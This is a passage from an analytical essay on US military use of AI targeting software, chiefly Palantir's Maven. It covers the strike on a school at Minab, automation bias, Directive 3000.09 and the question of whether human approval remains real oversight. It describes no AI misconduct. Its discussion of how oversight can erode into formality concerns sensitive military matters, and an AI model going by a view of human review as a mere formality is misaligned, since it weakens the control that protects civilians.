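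Palantir replied that neither the data nor the job of spotting flaws in the intelligence was its responsibility, and that no evidence pointed to a failure of its software. After the strike, however, it added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies.

These accounts could be compatible. Some people could have put the school on the list by mistake, and others could have left it there because they assumed the software would catch such mistakes. If Palantir's defence is right, those staff would have been trusting Maven to do something it was not designed to do. That would be a failure of what Lee and See called specificity.

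AI abilities can be very uneven, so it is easy to assume wrongly that a system good at one task will be good at another. Nichols gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which solved a robotics task rated at 30 hours in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a much older model had solved. Someone who has watched Maven find hidden launchers might well assume it can also spot an old database entry.

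But the evidence for this explanation is weak. "Some personnel" doesn't indicate how many people, and they were describing their expectations after a disaster. They also have a reason to blame the software, as Palantir does to blame the data.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers knew what they were risking. They knew that bombing the wrong building could kill civilians, but if they believed that this one belonged to the Iranian navy, they would have seen little danger of that, like Carol, the operator who thought that real bombers were part of an exercise. In that case, their approval doesn't show that they would have trusted Maven with the lives of 100 children, because they did not know that they were making that choice.

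CENTCOM has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This may be the right response, because an automatic comparison with public maps could have caught the error. But using more AI for verification also gives reviewers more reason to assume that the computer has already checked the intelligence.

### Approving and checking

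On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate* that critics at the hearing warned that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a London think tank, had similarly warned that automation bias could make approval a formality.

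*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, published by NOTUS, quotes an official giving the Pentagon's position before the hearing: "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". This doesn't answer the critics, because a person can approve every strike without checking any of them. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the "kill chain" (the steps from finding a target to striking it) and AI controlling it. If approval is only a formality, a system can go from supporting the kill chain to controlling it without anyone changing its permissions.

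Faster software can leave analysts more time for checking. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools analysts spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If software did all the collecting, a team with 100 working hours could spend about 97 more of them on analysis and checking.

| | Targets | Hours left for analysis | Analysis per target |
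|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 10 | 3 | 18 minutes |
| With it, same number of targets | 10 | 100 | 10 hours |
| With it, ten times the targets | 100 | 100 | 1 hour |
| With it, ten times the targets and a hundredth of the staff | 100 | 1 | 36 seconds |

Even at ten times the pace, the same team would have more time to review each target than before. They would lose that time only if commanders also cut staff, as the exercise with 20 people showed was possible. Real software would not eliminate all the work of collecting information, and CENTCOM has not published how many people reviewed its first 1,000 targets or how long they took. Erfan reports that, according to Bloomberg's investigation, reviewers had drastically less time than in past conflicts.

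Haste in February can't fully explain Minab, though. Satellite images suggest that walls had separated the school from the base by 2017, so analysts had about nine years to correct the entry. The rush may have removed the last chance to notice an error that analysts had already missed many times when working more slowly.

### What the Pentagon requires of an autonomous weapon

The Pentagon's rule for autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts to it, and show that it is robust enough to make unintended attacks unlikely. The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show the weapon's state and make clear how to switch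 its functions on and off. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The exemptions include certain supervised defences for bases and ships.

These requirements mainly concern trustworthiness, and several resemble the attributes that Sheridan assigned to the machine, such as reliability, robustness and understandability. The requirement for a clear interface should also help operators calibrate their trust. But a weapon that passes every test can be fielded even if its operators do not trust it.

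As a safety rule, the directive seems right not to require trust. The Patriot crews in 2003 had learned to trust their system, so it would have passed a rule that required trust. The directive also leaves people responsible for what a weapon does. The official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of any AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". By that standard, trusting Maven doesn't excuse an officer who approves a bad target.

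Maven mostly falls outside the directive, because it proposes targets and leaves the attack to people. In June 2026, a House committee's defence bill would have required the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which one analyst called a "big change" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). A Senate version would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgement. It doesn't define that judgement, so it could leave the argument about formal approval unresolved.

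President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September 2026, but there seems to have been no report of a new version since. Better wording may not help much if nobody can test the systems. In a study guide on Epic Fury, the Royal Australian Air Force cites experts' warnings that the Pentagon lacks the staff and facilities to independently verify rapidly changing AI systems.

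### Did trust come first?

The military may have built up trust in Maven before the war. The project was nearly nine years old, units had used it in exercises, and it had more than 20,000 users by May 2025. Some of those users must have come to trust it through experience, as the F-16 pilots did with Auto-GCAS. But officials have cited the number of users and the speed of the software as evidence of success, and neither measures trust. On 9 March, nine days after the first strikes, the Pentagon decided to make Maven a permanent, separately budgeted programme, so that formal sign of confidence followed the system's use in this war.

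On another reading, leaders ordered people to use AI, whether or not those people came to trust it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force in a memorandum to speed up adoption. In June, Trump directed the military to adopt AI even faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Only the January memorandum came early enough to explain what happened in February.

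In 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "Supply Chain Risk" after the company refused to drop its restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. American forces nevertheless reportedly used Claude through Maven in the war. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said the department had depended on a single AI supplier and could not easily switch. The dispute was about Anthropic's terms rather than Claude's accuracy, so operators may have trusted its answers, but dependence explains the continued use at least as well as trust does.

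GenAI.mil, the department's AI service, shows how quickly use can grow under such pressure. It gained its 1.5 million users in six months, or more than 8,000 a day. Nichols credits the Uncle Sam poster, although free access to a useful tool would attract many people without one. He cites a DefenseScoop article from the service's first weeks, which reported that users had mixed reactions and many questions. If so, many people started using the service before they had made up their minds about it.

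That is decent evidence against a strict reading of Sheridan's claim, that nobody uses a machine without trusting it. But it does not easily apply to targeting, because a sergeant who asks a chatbot to tidy up a memo risks only a clumsy sentence, and she can read the result before sending it.

The remaining reading is that operators worked too fast for trust to affect how much they relied on the software. An operator with half a minute for each target may approve them all whether or not she trusts the software, like the operator with forty tracks on her screen. This reading fits the critics' warning to Congress and the reports of hurried work. It fits less well with fixed targets, which people had years to examine. It also does not explain why commanders chose that pace. They may have trusted Maven to keep the error rate low, or they may have wanted to hit Iran hard and accepted the errors.

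The second and third readings together fit the public evidence better than the first. Leaders decided that the force would use AI, and the pace of the campaign probably limited how far operators could act on any doubts. Trust may still have affected what people bothered to check, as Bloomberg's report about CENTCOM suggests. This judgement is tentative because nearly all the evidence comes from officials promoting the tools or anonymous sources explaining a disaster.

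Records of individual decisions, together with trust ratings from before and during the war, could settle the matter.

| Reading | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| Trust came first | Units that trusted Maven more before the war used it more, and operators rejected its proposals most often where it was weakest |
| Orders came first | Use jumped after an order, including among people who gave Maven low ratings |
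| Speed left no room | As targets per hour rose, operators rejected fewer proposals, although their trust and Maven's accuracy stayed the same |

Investigators would also need to know which units could have declined to use Maven. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026) were still setting out in *Questions for Congress* what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI in targeting and protecting civilians. The unreleased Minab review may already contain part of the answer, if investigators asked CENTCOM's staff what they thought Maven was checking and whether they had time to check it themselves.
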